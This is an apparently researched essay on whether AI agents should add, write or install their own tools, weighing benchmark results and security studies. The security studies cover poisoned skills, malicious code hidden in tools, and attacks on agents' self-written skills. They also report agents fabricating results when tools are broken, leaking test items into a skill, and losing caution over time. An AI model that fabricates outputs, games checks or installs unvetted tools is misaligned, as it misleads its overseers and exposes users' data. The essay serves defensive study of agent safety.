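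The payment connector can add payees, draft payments and release them. Because it touches money, the agent's request to add it goes to the finance manager. She approves drafting only and releases each payment herself on the bank's website. If an invoice gives a new account number, the draft fails, because the agent can draft payments only to accounts on file. She could still release a payment for an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier. If the connector couldn't be limited to drafting, she would refuse it, and the agent would go on producing its list.

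The agent has written a script that looks for duplicate invoices. It runs in the sandbox on copies of 200 old invoices for which the company knows the right answers. The tester adds some credit notes, in which a supplier gives money back, and the script wrongly treats them as bills. The company therefore keeps it out of the active pool for now, though the agent could still use it in the sandbox on copies of new invoices, with a clerk checking the results. The agent corrects the error, the script passes, and a colleague who can read code finds nothing suspicious. The script then enters the active pool with read-only access.

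### Objections from both sides

Supporters of self-managed toolsets will say that this is too slow. The reader was available in seconds, but the connector had to wait for the manager and the script might have taken a week. A catalogue is also least useful for rare tasks, because nobody vets tools that few people need.

Companies can keep the strictest checks for the riskiest tool requests. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. IMDA reports that the lowest levels go through a light review, while higher ones may need testing and a review by the company's technical architects. A company could sort tools in the same way.

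Many rare tasks don't need a lasting tool either. For the laboratory with the obsolete instrument, the agent can write a conversion program, run it in the sandbox on copies of the files, hand over the results and then delete the program. The objection still holds for a new tool that must change something in an outside system, because the agent has to wait for a person. If the need arises at night, the work stops until morning.

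Defenders of a fixed toolset worry that the limits will erode. Each exception saves somebody time, so the catalogue of allowed tools grows and the limits rise. Some of the companies in Singapore's framework already expect to loosen their controls. Dayos plans to reconsider whether its agent could handle some of the requests it is not currently allowed to handle. At Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, employees vet every outside message before it reaches the public-facing agent, but the company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent improves.

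Loosening a limit after good results isn't necessarily erosion, and the six cyber agencies recommend something similar when they advise phased deployment. The danger is that limits loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them. Having access expire helps, because it then shrinks unless someone renews it. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Few rejections and very quick decisions may mean that people have stopped reading the requests, though few rejections could also mean that the requests are sensible.

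Limits on a fixed toolset can also be too loose, as in the six agencies' procurement scenario. But under the middle view, administrators have more limits to maintain, and relaxing just one under pressure may be enough to let in a bad tool.

Another objection is that admission procedures assess tools one at a time. IMDA gives an example of two instructions stored in an agent's memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each seems reasonable, but together they lead the agent to send the company's financial data to an attacker. Two tools could combine in the same way, even though each might pass its own audit.

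Forbidding certain combinations in the ceiling helps, if people can think of them in advance. Splitting the work among narrow agents helps more, because the agent that gathers the data then cannot send it out. But agents that work together exchange messages, so that agent could pass the data to another that can send it out. IMDA therefore recommends that agents communicate in fixed formats instead of free text, and that organisations limit the memory agents share.

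## Whether managing its own tools makes an agent better at its work

Supporters of self-managed toolsets expect an agent that can get its own tools to finish more of its tasks. That expectation combines three claims, and proof of one wouldn't prove the others:

- An agent does better if it searches a pool of tools than if it reads the whole list.
- An agent does better if it can add tools from outside than if its set is fixed.
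- An agent writes better tools for itself than people write for it.

### Searching a pool or reading the whole list

Fei and colleagues tested MCP-Zero, in which the model writes a request for the tool it needs, on 48 tools from a benchmark called API-Bank. They compared it with the standard method, which puts every tool's description in the model's context. The scores show how often each method picked the right tool for a single question:

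| Model | All 48 tools listed | MCP-Zero searches the 48 | Only tools from the right field listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5** | 69.2% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 94.7% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5** | 94.2% | 96.6% | 92.8% |

Searching for tools raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, by 26 points. The other two models, both from 2025, gained 0.5 and 2.4 points, and in longer conversations GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with search than with the full list. When Fei and colleagues hid the right tool among up to 2,797 others, search improved Gemini's accuracy but not GPT-4.1's. Search may therefore improve accuracy mainly for older or weaker models. The saving in context is more likely to last as models improve, since the full list of 48 tools took up about 6,300 tokens and MCP-Zero needed 111.

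Two of the three models did best with a short list of tools from the right field. The token counts suggest that such a list held only two or three tools, so the choice was easy. Someone setting up an agent for one narrow job can often make a list like that. The test stopped once the method had picked a tool, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have finished the task.

Newer evidence comes from tests of skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 87 tasks from eight fields, such as finance and cybersecurity, each with skills written by people and an automatic test of the result. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) mixed these skills into a pool of about 34,000, most of them from public repositories, and measured the share of the right ones that appeared in the top five search results.

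A search that used the task description as its query found 47% of the right skills. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and refined its own queries, the same kind of search found 63%, and the best combination of search methods found 65.5%. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding that the user's own words make a poor query. But even the best combination missed about a third of the right skills, a problem that an agent with a short fixed list avoids.

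These results support arrangement (b), a searchable pool of tools that people have connected, but they give no reason to let an agent install anything. Arrangement (b) is compatible with all three views.

### Adding skills from outside

Liu and colleagues also measured how many tasks agents completed, under conditions that come close to a test of the arrangements. They used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and ran each one three times per condition:

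| Skills available to the agent | Closest arrangement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the task, with an order to load them | (a) | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Written for the task, agent decides whether to load them | (a) | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A pool of 34,000 that includes those skills | (b) or (d) | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| The same pool without those skills | (e), finding only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
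| None | (a), with nothing added | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The agents did best when people chose their skills. The skills Claude found in the public pool raised its score by three points, or two to three tasks out of 84. Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower with the skills they found than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models waste effort following irrelevant instructions.

These results are weaker evidence for a fixed toolset than they appear, because no company would have either of the fixed sets in the table. In the top two rows, the agent has skills for the specific task it is given. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded, and its three skills supply the interface to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Liu and colleagues think that this nearly gives away the solution. Li and colleagues maintain that the skills hold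 general expertise, since contributors wrote them independently of the benchmark and reviewers rejected any that leaked answers. Even if Li and colleagues are right, a company's administrator would have to choose a fixed toolset without knowing what tasks will come up.

The bottom row is unrealistic in the other direction, because a sensible administrator would have installed something. A fair fixed set might be 20 skills that suit a department's usual work. The experiment doesn't include such a set, but its score would probably fall between the two extremes.

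The benchmark also favours skills in general, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Human-written skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, but the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary workload.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 avoids this problem. Its 89 command-line tasks weren't designed with skills in mind, and nobody wrote skills for them. Searching the public pool raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell by half a point. Liu and colleagues then had each agent attempt the task, judge which of the skills it had found were useful, and combine those into new ones before starting again. This brought Claude to 65.5%, Kimi to 56.2% and Qwen to 49.1%.

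The agents without skills had no such rehearsal, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempt. But on SkillsBench, when the pool held no skills written for the tasks, the same rehearsal did not help Claude and added only two or three points for the other models. This suggests that good source material matters more than practice alone.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out. Public skills may contain solutions to public benchmark tasks, and Liu and colleagues' filters for licence, format and duplicates wouldn't remove such solutions.

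The Terminal-Bench results are the best evidence here for letting agents add skills from outside. They support the middle view as much as they support full self-management, because a company could vet a similar pool of skills and offer it as a catalogue.

All these agents had a command line, even the ones without skills, so the experiments mostly tested the effect of added know-how rather than added access. If a task requires a database that the agent can't reach, the agent will fail however well it works, and the right connector makes success possible. That benefit hardly needs a benchmark to confirm it, but a tool that opens up a new system also tends to carry more risk than a page of instructions.

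### Skills that agents write for themselves

Alita scored 75.15% on the GAIA benchmark, but that score is for the whole system and doesn't show how much its self-written tools contributed. GAIA's questions have been public since 2023, some with their answers, so an agent that searches the web may find an answer instead of working it out.

A better test compares tools by different authors on the same tasks. Three studies from 2026 do this for skills, all using SkillsBench. Li and colleagues had an agent write skills for a task, then had a fresh agent solve the task with them. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) let the agent practise on a variant of each task and revise its skill based on how well other agents did with it. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues) used a similar method, but its agent could also improve its own instructions for revising skills.

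| Study | Model | No skills | Agent-written, without practice | Human-written | Agent-written, revised after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9% | 32.0% | 43.6% | 56.9% |
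| Tao and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

In four of the five rows, skills that an agent wrote without practice were worse than none. Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out why. In one, the agent wrote that a 3D scan used millimetres and built in a conversion, so the agent that relied on this skill gave a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. In another, the agent used up the run writing the skill before it had produced a solution. One of the few successes was due to a leak, because the agent had written the skill inside the test environment and listed the exact items that the automatic test would check.

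In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the new skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores fell by about 11 points, since an unopened skill shouldn't change the score. Missing runs may account for a little of the drop. Li and colleagues had 253 of the 261 planned results for Gemini, and if they counted the other eight as failures, that could have lowered the score by up to three points.

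The size of the loss has also varied between two editions of SkillsBench, neither of which found a gain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average in the earlier edition.

Agent-written skills outperformed human-written ones in both studies that allowed practice. This is the strongest evidence for letting agents write their own. In Zhang and colleagues' method, agents make four graded attempts at the practice task, each with a different strategy. The system compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill, and a separate agent checks it for faults such as answers copied from the practice task. A second round then tests and revises the skill. The score was 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two, at a cost of about $4 per task. Compared with human-written skills, the final versions did better on 24 tasks,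 the same on 38 and worse on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested on held-out versions of the tasks, which reduces the risk of leaked answers. They also gave the same practice material to an adapted version of Anthropic's skill-writing tool. The skills it wrote scored only 33.9% and cost about $7 per task, so neither access to the practice material nor a larger budget was enough.

The human-written skills came from public repositories or their authors' earlier experience, without the benefit of eight graded attempts at almost the same task. The study therefore tests the effect of practice as much as the difference between agents and people. A person who could read the records of those eight attempts might write a better skill than either the agent-written or the existing human-written ones.

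The 13-point lead is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues used the same model and agent software on nearly the same tasks, and their agents scored 51.2% with human-written skills, not 43.6%. That would cut the lead to less than six points. When Tao and colleagues repeated the SkillEvolver method with GPT-6 Luna, the method scored 54.5%, slightly below the human-written skills.

Tao and colleagues' own method did better, beating human-written skills by 4.3 points. Much of this lead comes from five mathematics tasks, on which the agent's skills scored 92% and the human-written ones 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the lead was about one point. Human-written skills were well ahead in cybersecurity (69% to 51%), natural science (67% to 57%) and finance (38% to 27%). The method also led overall with another model (by 5.3 points) and with other agent software (by 3.6 points).

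Human-written and agent-written skills also helped on different tasks. Tao and colleagues looked at tasks the agent never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human-written skills. With its own skills, the agent solved these only 29% of the time. But its own skills also let it solve about 30% of attempts on 19 tasks where it had failed both alone and with human-written skills. A company might do better using both kinds of skill than choosing one.

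**Rare tasks.** The successful methods require a practice version of the task and an automatic way to grade attempts, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these methods work only where the grading is reliable. The laboratory with the obsolete instrument may have neither. Rare tasks like this one are central to the case for self-managed toolsets, but the agent would have to write its tool for them without graded practice, the method that did worst.

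The evidence therefore supports agent-written skills for frequent tasks with checkable results. This fits the middle view because frequent tasks also leave time to test a skill and have a person review it before it is used. Tao and colleagues recommend human review because their skills contain scripts that an agent may run without asking the user.

### Whether results get worse as a toolset grows

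The effect is clearest for Claude 3.5 in Fei and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 97.6% with the short list to 69.2% with all 48 tools. The newer models lost far less accuracy or none.

Newer models can still do worse when given extra tools that look relevant. Liu and colleagues added similar skills from the public pool to the human-written ones, bringing the total to just five skills. Claude's score fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it loaded all the right skills fell from 49% to 31%. Qwen's score rose by two points, so the effect isn't universal.

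Li and colleagues found that human-written skills raised scores by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, but by only 10 points on tasks with four or more. The two groups contained different tasks, so the number of skills may not explain the difference. Length also seems to matter. Compact skills added 19 points and the longest ones added less than one, though only five tasks had skills that long.

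An agent that keeps every tool it finds would run into this problem, and so would one whose administrator installs 50 tools just in case. The results support removing unused tools, whether the agent or a person manages them.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies compares all five arrangements. A decisive experiment would use one model, one set of tasks and one budget. An administrator would read a description of a department's work, without seeing the tasks, and have a day to prepare:

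- **(a)** She chooses 20 tools, and the agent uses only those.
- **(b)** She connects several thousand tools, and the agent searches them.
- **(c)** The agent starts with the 20 tools and can ask her for more during office hours.
- **(d)** The agent starts with the 20 and can add others from a catalogue that people vetted beforehand.
- **(e)** The agent starts with the 20 and can add tools from open sources. One group may only find tools, another may only write them, and a third may do both.

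The budget would cover all the agent's searching, writing and testing. Under (a), the agent could use the same amount for extra attempts or practice, so that no arrangement does better merely by using more computing. The testers would record the administrator's hours separately, because saving her time is part of the case for self-management.

The tasks would be new and unpublished, and the testers would check the agent's web traffic for leaked answers. Some tasks would recur, some would appear only once, and some would require a system that nobody had connected. The agent would also have to do the tasks in sequence, so that a tool from one task could help or hinder it in later ones. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that SkillsBench doesn't test this, because its agents write a skill after seeing the task and use it immediately. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents accumulate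 and revise skills across tasks, would be a better model.

The experiment would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 55% one takes about 1,600 independent runs per arrangement, or fewer if every arrangement is tested on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues did 415 test runs per condition (83 tasks, five times each).

If (b) did as well as (e) on all three kinds of task, there would be little performance reason to let agents go beyond the tools people have connected. If (e) led only on one-off tasks, a company could let the agent write temporary tools in a sandbox and keep its lasting toolset under human control. If (e) clearly beat (d) on recurring tasks, that would count most against the middle view, because limiting the agent to the vetted catalogue would then mean the company got less work done every day.

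## Whether agents can tell a safe tool from an unsafe one

An agent that adds tools by itself must also judge whether they are safe, unless somebody vetted them beforehand. It can write a tool with a security flaw or adopt one that somebody else made harmful on purpose. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents for both mistakes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a paper on "misevolution", where an agent changes itself in a way that leads to unintended harm.

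### Tools that agents write and reuse

Shao and colleagues built an agent on the same principles as Alita, the research system that writes tools it lacks and stores them for later. They gave it 25 pairs of tasks, each pair based on a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive file into a folder and may write a tool to do so. It then unpacks a second archive, which someone may have designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. A tool that unpacks any archive without checking it completes the first task correctly but can overwrite those files during the second.

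A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the record of each second task and classified the agent's behavior as safe or unsafe. If the behavior was unsafe, the model classified the cause as either a flawed tool or careless use of a sound one, such as skipping a check.

| Model | Unsafe overall | Flawed tool | Flawed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 68% | 32% | 36% |
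| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The mean unsafe rate is 65.5%, with 34.5 points from flawed tools and 31 from flawed use. Shao and colleagues give the rate as "over 76%" in their introduction, but 76% is the result for the worst of the eight models. The ranking of the models means little because the best and worst differ by only five of 25 cases.

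Gemini's verdicts can be wrong, so human judges with expertise in AI safety also reviewed all 25 cases for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Their agreement with Gemini was 0.72 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to trust the overall results, but not every individual verdict.

The agent's instructions probably made the results worse, because they offered a reward for creating helpful tools and a million dollars for a correct solution, and didn't mention security. The experiment therefore measures what agents do when nobody asks them to be careful. This is realistic, since few users who want a file unpacked will warn the agent about malicious archives.

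The rates also don't isolate the effect of keeping tools, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have left out the same check. Keeping the tool does make the mistake worse, since the agent repeats it every time it uses the tool.

Flawed use is harder to prevent by inspecting tools. Shao and colleagues also wrote five more everyday cases, and in one an agent makes a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later uses it on medical records, where it leaves in patients' ages and postal codes, which could be used to identify them. The tool does what its author intended, and a reviewer who saw it when it was made would have had no reason to reject it.

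*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that success on one task is evidence that a tool is useful but doesn't authorise the agent to use it more widely. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a programming agent that completed a task in an unsafe way, saved the procedure as a skill, and followed it again in a new session. On this evidence, a company should check a tool both when the agent adds it and when the agent first uses it for a new kind of data. Shao and colleagues similarly suggest scanning each new tool and having a language model check it at each reuse, but they didn't test this.

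### Tools with hidden malicious code

To test how agents handle other people's tools, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, including the protein-folding program AlphaFold. They used a language model to choose where the code would fit and to disguise it as a normal part of the project. They then discarded the versions that could do no real harm, which left 371 samples. They gave each sample to six models as text and asked them to turn the project into an MCP tool.

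| Model | Refusal rate | Samples refused (of 371) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B** | 7.28% | 27 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 4.85% | 18 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.70% | 10 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 2.16% | 8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.27% | 1 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.27% | 1 |

In the introduction, Shao and colleagues write that agents failed to reject malicious tools "nearly 93% of the time". That is the best model's result. The six models together failed about 97% of the time.

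These rates are very low, but the request steered the models away from the malicious part, which was in the code. Their instructions were to rely mainly on the project's readme file, which describes what the software does, and to treat the code as something "for reference and for check". A person with the same instructions and deadline might also have skimmed the code.

The "refusal rate" also covers more than refusals. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the model had noticed any security problem or built any protection into the tool, so a model that packaged the project with a warning could count as having refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the six models under test, so it judged its own work. All 371 samples came from eight projects, which limits their variety.

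### The effect of asking agents to check

Shao and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models to assess whether the project was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. Qwen2.5-72B improved much less. They infer that the stronger models could already recognise much of the malicious code but treated projects as safe by default, and that a model that analyses code poorly gains little from a reminder.

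This is the most encouraging result in the paper, since adding one instruction takes almost no effort. But Qwen3-235B still accepted 115 of the 371 malicious projects. An attacker who can try several disguises would need only one to be accepted.

The improvement may also have come with more refusals of safe tools. All 371 samples were malicious, so a model that refused every project would have scored 100%. We would need the refusal rate for the same eight projects without the malicious code to know how much of the 69% reflects an ability to tell unsafe tools from safe ones.

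The rate at which an agent refuses harmless tools matters because most tools are harmless. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 tools, ten of them malicious, and refuses 69% of the malicious ones and 5% (an invented figure) of the harmless ones. It would correctly refuse about seven tools and wrongly refuse about 50, so only about one refusal in eight would be justified. Users who noticed this might well remove the instruction.

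A refusal is also useful only if the agent then admits that it couldn't do the task. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks with deliberately broken tools. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-480B in 63%, and both rates rose by ten points when the agents had access to a store of past plans. This also weakens the argument that a missing tool is a safe kind of failure.

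An agent's caution can also weaken as it learns. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent collect lessons from ordinary tasks over three rounds. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious software. With the lessons in its context, it refused 54.4%, and adding a reminder to treat them only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. The requests were openly harmful and didn't involve disguised tools, so the result doesn't show that the agent had become worse at spotting an unsafe tool. But it suggests that a company can't rely on a single test of an agent's judgement if the agent keeps learning.

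All the models in the two tool tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The choice of model matters. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of programming agents working on poisoned code repositories, found that changing the model but not the surrounding software shifted the attacks' average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. The figures of 7% and 69% may therefore not hold for current agents, and only repeating the tests would show whether they do.

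### OpenClaw and Hermes

More recently, Lin and colleagues attacked the June 2026 versions of OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-5. They used 40 scenarios, ten each against the agent's correct behaviour, the secrecy of its internal data, its availability and its users' privacy. They ran each scenario three times.

When a user installs a Hermes skill from a public hub, a scanner checks it first. Hermes also reviews its own conversations in the background and writes skills based on them, but the scanner doesn't check those skills by default.

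| Agent and route | Attacks that left something lasting | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Hermes, skills it writes itself** | 40 | 0 |
| **Hermes, skills from the hub** | 39 | 1 |
| **OpenClaw** | 0 | 40, all held for the user's approval |

The scanner flagged three more of the hub skills in one run out of three, but the attacks succeeded anyway. Lin and colleagues say in their abstract that the scanner's success rate of 2.5% (one in 40) is for the skills that Hermes writes itself. The rate is actually for the hub skills, since the scanner never examined the skills Hermes writes.

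A user could switch the scanner on for self-written skills, but judging by its record on hub skills, it would still catch very few malicious ones. Lin and colleagues explain that when a model turns a conversation into a skill, it rewrites a hostile instruction as tidy, documented code. The scanner, which also relies on a language model, receives only the tidy version.

Hermes also trusts a skill more if it wrote the skill itself. Authorship is a poor test of safety for an agent that reads outside material, because its ideas come not only from its developers but also from web pages, documents and messages, any of which an attacker may have written.

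OpenClaw got a perfect score because it queued each proposed change for the user's approval, which Lin and colleagues counted as a block. It didn't have to recognise any of the attacks. No users took part, so the experiment can't show how many of the 40 changes they would have approved, but it does show that OpenClaw made no lasting changes without a person's consent.

Lin and colleagues designed the 40 scenarios after studying how the two programs work, rather than sampling them from ordinary use. A rate of 100% therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often anyone exploits it. Some scenarios contain no malicious code. In one group, the agent accumulates skills or memories until it slows down, which reflects poor maintenance more than poor judgement.

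Lin and colleagues' severity ratings are judgements. Their count of the areas that Hermes's design exposes also varies: they give four in one part of the paper and seven in another, compared with two for OpenClaw.

### How many public skills are malicious

The danger to an agent also depends on how often it meets a malicious tool. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Neither registry vets what it lists. The team narrowed the collection down in stages:

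1. Software searched the skills' code and instructions for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords. It flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each of these in a closed environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded what the skill did. In 762 cases, it did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 630. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

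The true share is probably higher. Two researchers rechecked a tenth of the flagged skills that the team had not confirmed as malicious. They found attacks that the test had missed in 1.9% of these, which would add about 80 skills overall. Another 93% contained code that had not run during each skill's 60-second test. If all that code were malicious, which is unlikely, the share would be about 4%. The remaining 94,093 skills matched no suspicious pattern, so the team never ran them.

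Other counts use different methods and definitions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a scan of three marketplaces for, among other things, skills that hide a harmful function behind a legitimate one. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit that looked for vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or not.

| Count | Skills examined | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
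| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 hidden malicious | 0.06% |
| Audit cited in *SkillProbe* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |

The shares in the table differ so much because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues point out that the audit flagged risky patterns without establishing whether a skill's author meant harm or had made a mistake, or whether the code would ever run. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability as those without.

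*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) also distinguishes skills designed to cause harm from skills that have too much authority. A skill that tidies a mailbox may contain no malicious code and still be able to delete every message. A scanner for malicious code would rightly pass it, but an attacker who later took control of the agent could use that ability.

An agent can't rely on appearances to find malicious skills. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection looked like a calculator but gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The length of a skill's main file had no relation to how many harmful elements the skill contained. About 84% of those elements were in the main file, which contains the instructions to the agent, and less than 9% were in scripts, so a conventional scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

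One attacker produced 54% of the confirmed malicious skills by using a template to imitate well-known brands. A registry that recognised the template could remove many of these skills at once. Because one template can produce many skills, the share of skills that are malicious can also change quickly. For example, the security company Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub more than doubled in about two weeks.

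These figures are for skills. Liu and colleagues left out MCP servers, private collections and AI companies' official ones, so their 0.16% doesn't apply to an agent that uses only those.

### What happens over many additions

The chance of picking up a bad tool grows with each addition, but more slowly if the agent refuses some of the bad ones. Let *p* be the share of candidate tools that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious tools that the agent refuses, and *n* the number of candidates it considers. The chance that it admits at least one malicious tool is then

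P = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Shao and colleagues' best refusal rates without and with the safety instruction, 7.28% and 69%, give the following results:

| Malicious share (*p*) | Refusal rate (*r*) | 50 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 7.28% | 37% | 99% |
| 1% (invented) | 69% | 14% | 79% |
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 7.28% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 69% | 2% | 22% |

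If 1% of candidate tools were malicious and an agent refused none, it would have a 39% chance of admitting at least one malicious tool among 50 candidates. An agent that refuses 7.28% of malicious tools is hardly safer. The safety instruction makes a real difference over 50 candidates, but over 500, even the more careful agent has a substantial chance of admitting a malicious tool.

The calculation assumes that the agent adds every tool it doesn't refuse, that it meets malicious tools as often as they occur in the registry, and that it recognises real ones as often as it recognised those in the experiment. It also treats each candidate as an independent draw. None of these assumptions is quite true. Attackers raise *p* by choosing names and descriptions that agents are likely to search for, while an agent that prefers well-known publishers lowers it. If one attacker makes dozens of similar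 skills, an agent that misses one will probably miss the others. The agent may also install only a few of the tools it considers, which reduces the risk. The table therefore shows how the risk grows but doesn't forecast it for any particular agent.

The formula helps to compare the remedies. A vetted catalogue lowers *p*, better checks raise *r*, and a rule that an agent may look for a tool only when its task requires one lowers *n*. Under the invented 1% share, raising the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69% cuts the risk per candidate to a third. A catalogue that keeps out nine in ten malicious tools would cut it to a tenth, even if the agent's judgement didn't improve. This favours the middle view, provided the people who run the catalogue actually keep out that many.

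### Whether people do any better

Supporters of self-managed toolsets can reply that people install bad software too. The skills that Liu and colleagues found were on registries where developers pick skills for their programming agents. They also cite a finding that 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, reached end users. If people are no better than agents at spotting such packages, putting a person in charge of the toolset would cause delays without making it safer.

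The PyPI figure describes what happened to packages but doesn't show how many people looked at one and decided against using it. For a fair comparison, developers would have to judge the same 371 projects as the models, with the same instructions and a realistic amount of time. They would also have to judge clean versions, to measure how often they raise false alarms. Developers might not do well, because Shao and colleagues asked the model that hid the code to consider whether its changes would pass human inspection, so the samples were meant to deceive people as well.

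Even if people and agents were equally good at reading code, their risks would differ. An agent might go through 50 candidate tools in a week, which would take about four years for someone who installs one a month. Thousands of agents that run on the same model may also all fall for the same disguise, whereas one that fools a developer may not fool the next. But an agent can read every line of every candidate, which hardly anyone does, so a good model with the right instructions could judge tools better than people do when the harmful part is visible in the text.

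A person's main advantage in judging a tool may be knowledge that isn't in its code. A finance manager asked to approve a payment tool can know that the company already has one, or that invoices don't require it, without understanding how the tool works. Refusing it on those grounds would block it whether it was malicious or merely too powerful. But she would have no such grounds to refuse a malicious tool that does a job the company needs.

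People and agents would both judge those tools better by running them than by reading their code. When Liu and colleagues searched skills for suspicious patterns, fewer than 4% of the ones they flagged were confirmed as attacks. A trial with fake passwords, which exposes skills that steal them, separated most of the harmless ones from the rest. A company can run such a trial on every candidate, no matter who proposed it, but a skill that does nothing harmful until the trial is over will still pass.

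## Whether limits on an agent's tools can be enforced

The middle view, in which an agent extends its toolset within limits, works only if the limits are enforced. A fixed toolset also needs enforcement, since something has to stop the agent from going beyond it. Companies mostly rely on a person to approve the agent's requests and a list of the tools it may use. Both can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The person may approve a request without reading it, and a tool on the list may be able to do almost anything.

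### How carefully people read permission requests

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that approval at L4, where the user is an approver, can become "meaningless rubber stamping." They add that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit the user's inattention to get increasingly risky actions approved.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic reported approval rates of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands. If only one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

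The August article also describes a direct test of attention, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

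The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. The exact rate may therefore not apply to programmers who are risking their own files, but the fall over a session fits what psychologists know about repeated warnings.

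People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They also made sensible distinctions, as 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

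Yan's participants answered 18 plain-language requests that each included the recipient or amount, while a programmer may face hundreds of technical commands. People seem able to judge a few clear requests but not a long series of obscure ones.

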